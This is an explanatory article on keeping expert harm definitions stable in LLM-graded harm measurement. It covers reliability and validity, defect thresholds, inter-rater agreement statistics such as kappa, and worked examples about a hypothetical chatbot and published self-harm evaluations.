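# Keeping expert definitions of harm stable while automated measurement scales

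## The parts of an automated harm measurement, and what can move

Automated harm measurement uses software to estimate how often an AI system or online service produces harmful material. Experts define the harm in writing. A grader, usually a large language model (software trained on text that can follow written instructions), applies their definition to thousands or millions of items, and the share it marks as harmful becomes the reported rate. Companies quote these rates when they release a model. Auditors and regulators have also begun to rely on them, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026).

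The events being measured can be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures describe what users write and do not count harmful replies. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions, as its methods matured and as its users' behaviour changed, so a later rise would not by itself show that users' behaviour had changed.

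A hypothetical chatbot holds one million conversations a month, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) truly contain a reply that encourages self-harm. Nobody can observe harmfulness directly, as they can word count, so "truly" means that the experts who wrote the definition would find 1,000 such conversations if they read all one million carefully. They don't have time to do that, so the organisation has to judge from a grader's count whether its chatbot is getting better or worse.

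### From a contested idea to a rate

It can be hard to decide whether a reply encourages self-harm. Suppose a user asks the invented chatbot for a poem in which a character hurts herself and feels relief, and the chatbot writes it. A clinician may consider the poem encouragement, and a novelist may disagree. Someone has to settle such cases before anyone can count the replies that encourage self-harm.

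Political scientists ran into this problem with democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels between an idea and a number. The top level, the background concept, is all the meanings people attach to a word. The second, the systematized concept, is the formulation that one group of researchers adopts, usually as an explicit definition. The third, the indicator, is any systematic procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. Researchers work down the levels, and back up again when the scores surprise them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this scheme to generative AI. They call the third level "measurement instruments" and place annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules and aggregation procedures there.

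In harm measurement, the four levels become six steps because a policy decision comes between the label and the rate. The chatbot entries are invented.

| Step | For the invented chatbot | Level in Adcock and Collier's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Everything people might mean by "encouraging self-harm" | Background concept |
| Harm definition | The experts' statement of which replies count and which do not, including a ruling on requested fiction | Systematized concept |
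| Annotation guideline | Instructions, a severity scale from 0 to 7, and examples for each level | Indicator |
| Label | Severity 5 for one particular reply | Score |
| Defect definition | The organisation's rule that severity 4 or higher is a failure | Indicator |
| Rate | Conversations with a failing reply, divided by all conversations that month | Score, aggregated |

Wallach and colleagues work through the upper steps for text that demeans social groups. The team first picks the groups. It then searches the research literature for linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and decides how to combine counts of those patterns into an amount of demeaning text. The team recruits annotators or trains a classifier only after these decisions are made. Wallach and colleagues care about this order because far more people outside machine learning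 can dispute a list of patterns than can dispute a classifier. A disabled reader might object, for example, that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

This separation also helps distinguish two kinds of complaint. Adcock and Collier imagine a critic who disputes a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000, when the long-dominant party handed over power. The critic may mean that the score is wrong under the definition in use, or that the definition itself gets democracy wrong. Evidence about Mexico can settle the first complaint, but the second is about the concept, so rescoring Mexico will not resolve it. Similarly, someone who complains that the chatbot's grader "missed" the poem may mean that the grader misapplied the definition, which calls for a better grader, or that the definition is wrong, which calls for a different definition.

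Many evaluations skip the middle level. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. The makers of both gave only high-level definitions and left crowdworkers to decide the rest, including whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Among the AI safety benchmarks covered in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 79, or 38%, explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds with 29 experts and found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks measure and how they score it. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed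 12 practitioners, many of whom said they could not use public instruments because nobody had clearly defined what was to be measured. The sample was small and difficult to recruit, so it cannot show how common this complaint is.

The lower steps can change the result substantially even when the definitions have a common origin. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers. They collected replies from 13 openly available models, generating each reply once and scoring it with all five benchmarks' procedures. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97% of replies unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, whereas the scorer that marked 12%,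 from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful detail. Each procedure therefore applies its own unstated definition of harm. The study can't show how much each part of a scorer contributes to the gap, because every scorer combines a grader model, a prompt, a scale and a threshold.

### Microsoft's 2023 framework

Three years earlier, Magooda, Helyar and colleagues at Microsoft described most of this chain as a working system in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (2023). They built it on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They conceded that people reading outputs might catch nuance better, but said language models were spreading too fast for people to keep up.

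For each harm, domain experts supply conversation templates, lists of topics to slot into them, a harm definition, annotation guidelines with examples, and a defect definition. One model then plays the user. A template might make it "John", who is searching the web with a chatbot and must bring up a given topic. The system under test replies, and the framework treats it as a black box that takes in text and returns text. Afterwards GPT-4, acting as grader, applies the guidelines to each finished conversation and produces a severity score with a written reason. The final step is a division:

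defect rate = samples with severity above the threshold ÷ all samples

In its example, the paper defines a defect as severity 7 or higher on a scale of 1 to 10, but its formula counts only scores strictly above the threshold. Anyone who enters 7 as the threshold will silently drop every reply scored exactly 7.

Microsoft now sells a version of this chain in its Foundry service, and the self-harm evaluator shows how much the defect rate depends on the definition of a defect. The evaluator scores replies from 0 to 7 and by default fails anything above 3. Levels 0 and 1 cover self-harm terms used in an informational or educational sense. Levels 4 and 5 include content that encourages self-harm and content that mocks survivors. If a customer raised the threshold from 3 to 5, all of the level 4 and 5 content would pass, and the defect rate would drop although no label had changed. Because those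 levels combine mockery with encouragement, the number of failures also doesn't show how many replies encourage self-harm, so the invented chatbot's owners would need a narrower measure.

Magooda and colleagues compared their GPT-4 grader with human evaluators on one category, groundedness, which means whether an answer follows from the documents the system received. Each scored 266 examples from 1 to 5. The scores matched exactly in 60% of cases, were within one point in 80.5%, and were within two points in 93.6%.

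The last figure, 93.6% of scores within two points, is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. On a scale of 1 to 5, a program that always answered 3 would be within two points of the human score 100% of the time. In about 17 of the 266 examples, the human and model scores were at least three points apart, near opposite ends of the scale. The guideline may explain some of this disagreement. It specifies when to give a 5 and when to give a 1, but it reserves the numbers in between for cases where the answer can't be determined and doesn't explain how a 2 differs from a 4.

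Whether 60% is good or bad depends on how often two people would give the same score, and Magooda and colleagues said this still had to be measured. If trained people matched each other only 60% of the time, the grader would agree with them about as often as they agree with each other, but if they matched 95% of the time, the grader would be poor. Statistics for expert agreement also correct for matches that happen by chance. For hateful, sexual and violent content, the paper reports defect rates for three anonymous models, such as 14.9%, 14.4% and 13.2% for hate, but no agreement figures.

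They also wrote that results are only as reliable and valid as the experts' definitions, templates and guidelines. If those are bad, the software still produces a percentage and gives no warning. They called every defect rate relative. A rate of 0% means only that the system failed none of the tests in this set. Defect rates help in comparing two systems, or one system before and after a fix, but they do not estimate how often the public will encounter the harm.

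The measured amount of harmful content is not necessarily a lower bound, though they advise treating it as one because missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. Misses can be worse without being more common, and the same paper records the grader justifying a score by citing passages that were not in the sample. A grader that makes both kinds of error can overestimate or underestimate the true amount, so organisations that need an absolute rate have to correct for both.

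### Validity and reliability

Magooda and colleagues often use "valid" and "reliable" together, but the terms mean different things. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures the intended harm. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from bias, and add that validity is always a matter of degree.

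A measurement can be unreliable even when nothing else is wrong with it. Someone who measures a person's height carelessly, tilting the ruler a little differently each time, gets scattered readings, but if the ruler is accurate, they average out to the right height. In working systems, inconsistent scores seldom have such a simple cause. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, and they take the jump as a sign that the model was not measuring teaching. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent language-model grader on a test of chatbot answers gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

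Jacobs and Wallach use work by Obermeyer and colleagues on American health care as an example of a measurement that is reliable but not valid. Models there selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that cost tracks need. Costs are easy to record, and recording them again gives the same figure. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, so more accurate cost records would not have fixed the problem. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

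Graders can show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Nine models met the study's standard for consistency with a single reading, and the other three met it with two. Yet one model averaged 30 points above the human scores and another averaged 189 below. The human scores came from practice websites and are only moderately trustworthy, but the 219-point gap between the two models does not depend on them. All 12 models correlated about equally well with the human scores, so choosing a grader by correlation would not have revealed the problem. Although the study scored essays rather than harms, the same arithmetic applies, because repeated readings make a biased score steadier without reducing the bias.

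When GPT-4 gave different labels to the same sample, Magooda and colleagues ran the grader several times, for example five or seven, and kept the majority value. This improves reliability but not validity, and it takes five or seven times as much computation.

Reliability still matters for a rate, because random scoring errors can bias the count of failures. Suppose all 1,000 harmful conversations of the invented chatbot have a true severity of 4, the lowest failing level, and another 10,000 conversations have a true severity of 3. The grader scores one point too high in 10% of cases and one point too low in another 10%, so its average severity is right. But 1,000 of the 3s now fail and only 100 of the 4s now pass, so the organisation counts 1,900 failures instead of 1,000. The count is too high because far more conversations lie just under the threshold than just over it. Five independent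 runs with a majority vote on pass or fail would bring it down to about 1,080. Practitioners may be underrating reliability. Those Harvey and colleagues interviewed all considered validity when choosing an instrument, but most did not consider reliability at that point.

Researchers disagree about what a valid measurement has to match. Adcock and Collier require scores to match only the systematized concept, which is the specific definition a researcher adopts. They consider it important to debate whether that definition does justice to the background concept, but they treat that debate as separate from measurement validity. Wallach and colleagues also test the validity of the definition itself, asking whether it reflects the most salient aspects of the background concept. A team that keeps its definition fixed for ten years can meet the first standard throughout but may gradually stop meeting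 the second.

### Five things that can move

The first part that can move is the social norm, the shared sense of what is harmful. Adcock and Collier describe background concepts as fairly stable at any given time but changing over longer periods. By the late twentieth century, for example, scholars considered universal suffrage essential to full democracy, though it had not been considered so in the nineteenth century. Applying the later standard to the earlier period excludes the classic cases of early democratisation. Some researchers therefore judge each regime by the norms of its own day, while others keep one minimal definition for all periods. Suppose clinicians come to regard praise for extreme fasting as encouragement of self-harm. Nothing in the invented chatbot's pipeline changes, and the true count under the old written definition stays at 1,000, but that count now leaves out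 something many people consider encouragement of self-harm.

The written text changes when somebody edits it. If the experts add fasting to the harm definition and 300 more conversations qualify, the true count rises from 1,000 to 1,300 even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Such edits can be sound. Scholars of Latin America amended their definition of democracy after noticing that some elected governments lacked real power because the military controlled whole areas of policy. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it served the idea behind the original definition. A new threshold in the defect definition also changes the rate, usually with less discussion.

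Experts can also come to interpret an unchanged definition differently. Staff turn over, and people who have seen many cases make distinctions they didn't make at first. Even specialists disagree enough to leave room for such shifts. OpenAI reports that clinicians judging its model's replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. A shift in interpretation is hard to spot because organisations check their graders against expert labels, so if the experts' judgements change and the grader's don't, the grader appears to have got worse.

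The grader can also change, because many organisations rent the underlying model from another company, which updates or withdraws it on its own schedule. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, keeping the essays and scoring instructions the same. Grading severity shifted in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000, and one model became unavailable in the middle of the study. A team that switched versions without checking could have wrongly reported that a cohort's writing had suddenly become much worse.

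Content, meaning the conversations themselves, can change in two ways that call for opposite reactions. If the chatbot starts encouraging self-harm more often, the measured rate should rise, because the purpose of measuring is to detect that change. But the kind of conversation can also change, as when users pick up new slang or an updated chatbot replaces flat refusals with long, hedged answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that an automated judge may then work less well than it did on the replies used to validate it, even though the judge itself is unchanged. Wallach and colleagues also note that a random sample from one month represents typical use only if use does not look dramatically different in other months.

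All five can show up as the same symptom, a rate that differs from last month's or a label that differs from last year's. Jacobs and Wallach again use height as an example. An adult who measures shorter than they did decades ago may have been measured with a faulty ruler, or may have shrunk, as most people do with age.

Keeping a definition of harm stable means keeping both its written text and the way people and graders apply it the same. An organisation can easily freeze the text by giving it a version number and leaving it alone, but that does little good if this year's experts or this year's grader apply it differently. The norm and the content can still change. No measurement team controls the norm, which should be free to change when people learn something about a harm. The measurement also has to reflect changes in the content, because a rate that stayed the same while the chatbot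 got worse would be worthless.

The workable meaning of "stable" combines the other three. Under a given version of the text, experts should give the same conversation the same label, and the grader should give a matching one, no matter when either labels it. The text should change only when someone decides to change it. Most of the expense comes from checking that the labels stay consistent, which takes repeated expert labelling. Even then, this only makes the measurements comparable from month to month. By Adcock and Collier's narrower standard, the measurement can also stay valid as long as the text is unchanged, but by the wider standard of Wallach and colleagues, it becomes less valid as the norm changes, and checking the grader against the old text will not detect this.

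## Writing the harm definition and testing whether experts apply it alike

Repeated labelling can show whether experts still apply a definition as they used to, but only if they applied it alike to begin with, which they may not have done. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found good agreement among six clinicians who rated how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies on similar subjects barely agreed. Both groups of raters worked from a written guide, so a guide alone doesn't produce agreement.

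### Drafting the definition

Bentley and colleagues were testing VERA-MH, an open-source chatbot safety test made by Spring Health, an American mental-health company. There is no universal guideline for what a chatbot must do when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, so the VERA-MH team built its rating guide from recent research, advisories from clinical organisations, clinical practice guidelines, and comments from outside clinicians, regulators, AI developers and people with experience of mental-health problems or suicidal thoughts. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), the main paper on the test, most of the clinical expertise is in this guide, which will probably change more than any other part as views on best practice develop. The choice of experts matters a lot because every later label will follow their idea of the harm.

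The experts must first define where the harm begins and ends. A general framework for identifying AI harms from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which someone can observe and verify, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Encouragement in a chatbot's reply is intangible, and the organisation seldom learns whether the user acted on it, so the definition has to describe the reply rather than an injury. CSET notes that tangible harms give more consistent data, so a team defining encouragement should expect more disagreement than a team counting hospital admissions.

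A first draft of the definition for the invented chatbot might read as follows. A reply encourages self-harm if it urges the user to self-harm or presents self-harm as a good way to cope with distress. Factual information about risks and treatment does not count. Fiction that the user requested counts only if it recommends self-harm to the reader. Under this definition, the poem about a character who hurts herself and feels relief does not count as harmful, even if a clinician would disagree.

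A severity scale needs a description of every level. In VERA-MH, clinicians rate whether the chatbot detects potential risk, confirms it with a direct question, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and respects the limits of AI. On each of these five dimensions, they decide whether the chatbot followed best practice, did something suboptimal that was unlikely to hurt the user, or did something with a high potential for harm. They can also mark a dimension as irrelevant to the conversation. Offering help in an overwhelming or poorly targeted way is suboptimal, while failing to offer crisis resources to someone who needs them has high potential for harm. One criterion at the worst level gives the whole dimension that rating. Clinicians fill in a form with 30 items, each tied to one criterion, so they do not have to remember all this.

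Examples help most near the boundary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that people can reach very high agreement with minimal instructions when a dataset contains only clear cases. A guideline illustrated only with blatant cases can therefore look better than it is. Useful examples come in pairs that differ in one respect. For instance, the invented chatbot's poem is harmless, but it becomes harmful with an added last stanza that tells the reader to try it.

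The experts should rate how severe a reply is, and the organisation should decide what counts as a defect. If experts know that a severity of 4 blocks a release, some may hesitate to give a 4 to a reply they find bad but minor. Keeping the harm definition separate from the defect definition also saves expert time, because policy staff can change the threshold without anyone relabelling replies.

Next, the experts label a test batch separately. At Spring Health, six licensed clinicians completed training and calibration, and then three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. The researchers calculated agreement after every 30 conversations to catch drift. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.77, above the study's 0.70 threshold for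 reliable agreement.

Someone then has to settle the disputed labels. Bentley and colleagues had 450 ratings, covering 90 conversations on five dimensions. The three clinicians were unanimous on 336, split two to one on 113, and gave three different answers on one. The study used the majority answer as the reference label and the psychologist's answer for the three-way split.

While a definition is still in draft, knowing why experts chose a label is more useful than knowing which label won a vote. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that labellers record the guideline behind each label, since otherwise nobody can trace the label to a rule. If one expert fails the poem under "presents self-harm as a good way to cope" and another passes it under the fiction ruling, the writers know which two sentences conflict.

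They rewrite those sentences and test the new text on fresh items, preferably with some experts who took no part in the argument. Those who did will remember what they settled even if the new text omits it. One round may not be enough, partly because reading outputs can change what people count as a failure, an effect known as criteria drift.

### One intended reading, or each labeller's own

This procedure assumes that everyone should apply the same view of the harm. Röttger and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive if they ask labellers to apply one view, and descriptive if they ask labellers for their own views. To compare the two, they gave three groups of 20 people different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement.

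| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that labellers with little instruction fall back on their own views. This was one experiment on one harm, but it suggests that an organisation that gives its experts only a paragraph of policy may be collecting their personal opinions without knowing it.

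Descriptive labelling, which surveys labellers' own opinions, can reveal that one group finds a kind of message harmful and another does not. But a representative spread of views requires dozens or hundreds of labellers per item; Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people for only 15 examples. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect a real difference in beliefs or a labeller's mistake. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that a labeller misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the team can address either problem.

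The label itself should be prescriptive when a rate has to mean the same thing from month to month. This can reduce validity, because detailed rules raise agreement by leaving less to judgement, and sometimes judgement is what catches the harm. Suppose the invented chatbot's experts settle their disagreements by counting only replies that explicitly tell the user to self-harm. They would then agree almost every time, but they would not count a reply congratulating a user on having decided to hurt herself, because it contains no instruction. The count would be more reliable but would miss some of the worst replies.

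Somebody also has to choose which view the rules will enforce. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. They also see an advantage in writing the view down, because outsiders can then read it and object. A team can use both kinds of labelling in turn, first collecting clinicians' and users' own opinions on a few hundred replies to find where they disagree, and then writing a ruling for each disagreement. The team can't tell from these opinions which ruling is right, but it can see whose views each ruling rejects.

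### Agreement beyond chance

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, 72.5% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.15 because labellers guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 68% of the time anyway. Chance agreement is even higher when a harm is rare. Two people who each labelled one in a thousand conversations harmful at random would agree on 99.8% of conversations, almost always because both had labelled them harmless.

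Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two labellers, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts label 1,000 replies from the invented chatbot, from a batch that the organisation has stocked with difficult cases.

| | Expert B: harmful | Expert B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: harmful | 40 | 20 | 60 |
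| Expert A: harmless | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 replies, so observed agreement is 0.96. Each expert calls 6% of replies harmful. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would say "harmful" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time and both would say "harmless" 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.65.

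Now suppose the batch is balanced. Both experts say "harmful" 480 times, both say "harmless" 480 times, and they again disagree 40 times, 20 in each direction. Agreement is still 96%, but chance agreement is only 0.5, so kappa rises to 0.46 ÷ 0.5 = 0.92.

Both batches contain 40 disputed replies. The experts agree that 480 replies are harmful in the balanced batch, but only 40 in the other. There, when one expert calls a reply harmful, the second agrees only two times in three. The harmful share of that batch is 4% if the organisation counts only replies that both experts call harmful, and 8% if it counts replies that either expert calls harmful. Reporting only the 96% agreement would hide this difference.

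Because kappa depends on the mix of items, two teams' values are comparable only if their batches contain similar shares of harmful material. A kappa from a batch stocked with hard cases also doesn't describe agreement on live traffic. A random sample would help little, because 1,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's ordinary conversations would contain about one harmful reply. It is safest to publish the table of counts along with kappa.

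In practice, percentage agreement can be high even when kappa is low. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model's verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues matched expert labels in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, while kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39. The paper describes this as strong alignment, but on the scale it cites, from the statisticians Landis and Koch, these kappas are only "fair", below "moderate" and "substantial".

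A high kappa does not guarantee that other experts would agree or that the judgements are correct. The six VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health and calibrated together, so their kappa of 0.77 is good evidence that trained colleagues can apply the guide alike but weaker evidence about clinicians elsewhere. Experts can also agree because they share a mistaken belief, for example if they all rely on the same poor warning signs. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

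Small samples can also mislead. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 20 posts about suicide risk on a four-level scale. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, never by more than one level. But with only 20 posts, larger disagreements could affect up to about 14% of the full collection and still not appear in the sample. The paper appropriately concludes only that clinicians other than the scale's author can follow the scale, and it acknowledges that just one rater labeled the remaining 496 posts.

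### OpenAI's mental-health figures

In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's updated default model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in mental-health conversations. It judged responses against what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. OpenAI built the taxonomies and asked outside mental-health experts to review its definitions. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, but some may have only written model answers or given general advice, without labelling any replies.

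OpenAI reported the results below. The first two columns of figures show the fall in undesired replies, and the last shows the share of replies that automated graders judged compliant on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area.

| Area | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
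| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' figures, based on about 1,800 replies, are the lowest. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, and rated difficult conversations rather than ordinary traffic, so their lower figures don't show that the other methods' figures are too high.

The automated scores are less clearly defined. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for mental health and emotional reliance that match the announcement's when truncated to whole percentages, for example 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health. The announcement describes them as the share of replies that comply with desired behaviour, but the addendum describes them as the share in which a grader found nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. These descriptions imply different definitions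 of a defect, because a clumsy, unhelpful reply to a frightened user could pass the policy test and still fall well short of desired behaviour. According to the addendum, OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on a single verdict, whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no kappa, which depends on the share of replies the clinicians judged undesirable. If each clinician judged half of them undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each judged one in five undesirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

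Disagreement this large limits how well any grader can score against one clinician's labels. Suppose every reply has a correct answer and each clinician independently misses it 15% of the time. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time, near the middle of OpenAI's range, and a grader that made no mistakes would match either of them only 85% of the time.

The effect of expert disagreement on a reported reduction depends on the kind of disagreement. Random disagreement makes the reduction look smaller than it is. Suppose the true share of undesired replies falls from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%. A clinician who mislabels 15% of undesired replies and 15% of acceptable ones will count 43% as undesired before and 22% after, a reduction of only 49%. Random disagreement therefore gives no reason to think that the reported reduction of 65% to 80% is too high.

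Disagreement of principle between experts can raise or lower the measured fall in undesired replies. For example, two clinicians might each read 1,000 replies from an old model and 1,000 from a new one. Both object to the same 300 old replies and 60 new ones, but one is stricter and also objects to 250 more in each batch, which give a helpline number and then close the conversation. The two agree on 75% of replies in each batch, and neither has made a mistake. Yet the stricter clinician sees undesired replies fall by 44%, from 550 to 310, while the other sees them fall by 80%, from 300 to 60.

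All three of OpenAI's methods showed improvement, so the direction of the change is well supported. Its size is less certain because the 65% to 80% figure, as OpenAI's wording makes clear, measures departures from the company's own taxonomies. A clinician who would have written those taxonomies differently might get a different number.

### Careless error, ambiguous text and lasting disagreement

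More labels will average out careless mistakes but won't remove a difference of principle, so a team has to find out why its experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues set out to do this with three psychiatrists, who scored 360 replies from four language models on eight factors and mostly failed to agree. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. On one factor, agreement was worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm and least on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

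The correlation could be low partly because the items hardly differ, which also lowers kappa. Four modern chatbots may well have given replies of similar quality. But some raters also scored consistently higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the user engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Averaging a 1 from one of them with a 5 from another gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

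Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such disagreement, but the VERA-MH result suggests a qualification. Clinicians in that study reached 0.77 agreement on suicide risk, the subject that divided the psychiatrists most. They had concrete criteria and joint training, whereas the psychiatrists scored broader factors. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered. Still, a specific guideline can lead experts to label cases alike even if they disagree about whether the guideline is right. That is enough to keep a count stable, but it does not settle the definition of harm.

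To find out why experts disagree about an item, the team can return it to each of them with the relevant passage marked. An expert who overlooked a sentence will usually change the label, which suggests the original label was a careless error. If the experts read the guideline differently or imagined different users, the text is ambiguous, and the team should rewrite the rule or supply the missing context. If they understand the reply and the rule the same way and still differ, the disagreement will last, and someone with authority over the definition has to make a ruling or accept two labels.

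*Judgment Sieve* (2023) makes part of this routine by measuring each labeller's uncertainty about an item separately from disagreement within the group. Items that leave individuals unsure get more context, while items that divide the group go to a new group. Its members label the items again, discuss their differences and propose a general guideline to add to the instructions.

### Replies with more than one defensible label

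A single expert may consider two labels reasonable for the same reply. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They trace it to incomplete definitions and missing context, such as not knowing who is speaking to whom. Most labelling tasks make people choose one answer, which hides the indeterminacy.

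Suppose two groups of 100 labellers judge the invented chatbot's poem. In the first group, 75 accept only "harmless" and 25 accept only "harmful". In the second, 60 accept only "harmless", 10 accept only "harmful", and 30 find both reasonable. If everyone must pick one label and those 30 in effect choose at random, both groups split 75 to 25, even though 25 people accept "harmful" in the first group and 40 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis can recover this difference from forced choices unless the instructions tell people what to do when more than one label fits.

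The lost information affects which grader an organisation picks. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small came second to last when the researchers checked the models against people's forced choices. When they counted every label a person might find reasonable, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with the human decisions. The lost information can also affect the estimated share of toxic outputs. If just 5% of people's "not toxic" answers came from people who would also have accepted "toxic", that share doubled under a rule that counted an output as toxic when at least half of people would accept that label.

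They did not have human data on every label people found reasonable, so they assumed a range of values based on how the language models behaved. The experiments therefore show how wrong forced choices could be, but they don't measure the typical error.

Their simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell labellers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that is impractical, they suggest having labellers mark every label they could accept. This takes more thought per item, but only part of the set needs it. In their experiments, about 100 items labelled both ways were enough to correct the rest almost as well as complete data.

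A "maybe" option also keeps the harm definition separate from the defect definition. Suppose that, given this option, the invented chatbot's experts would move 200 of their 1,000 harmful conversations into "maybe", along with 400 that they had called harmless. The organisation would then have 800 clear cases and 600 arguable ones, and its monthly rate would be 0.14% if policy treats "maybe" as a failure and 0.08% if it doesn't. If the experts had to choose between harmful and harmless, the organisation would report 0.1%, and each expert would decide privately, case by case, whether an arguable conversation counts as a failure.

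### Discussing disputed items, or dropping them

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used both discussion and filtering to build a benchmark at Anthropic. The benchmark tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. This is very different from judging harm, but the experts' opinions were at least as hard to reconcile. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores individually.

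Baig and colleagues measured success by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had rated the same proposals but had not joined the conversation. Two people who have just discussed something may agree because one persuaded the other, so a team testing a harm definition should likewise look for agreement with experts who did not take part in the discussion.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals was better in 53% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49%, so discussion alone did not improve it. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but with only 70 comparisons before and 58 after, the rise could be due to chance. The evidence is better for combining discussion with counting only strongly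 confident judgements than for doing either separately.

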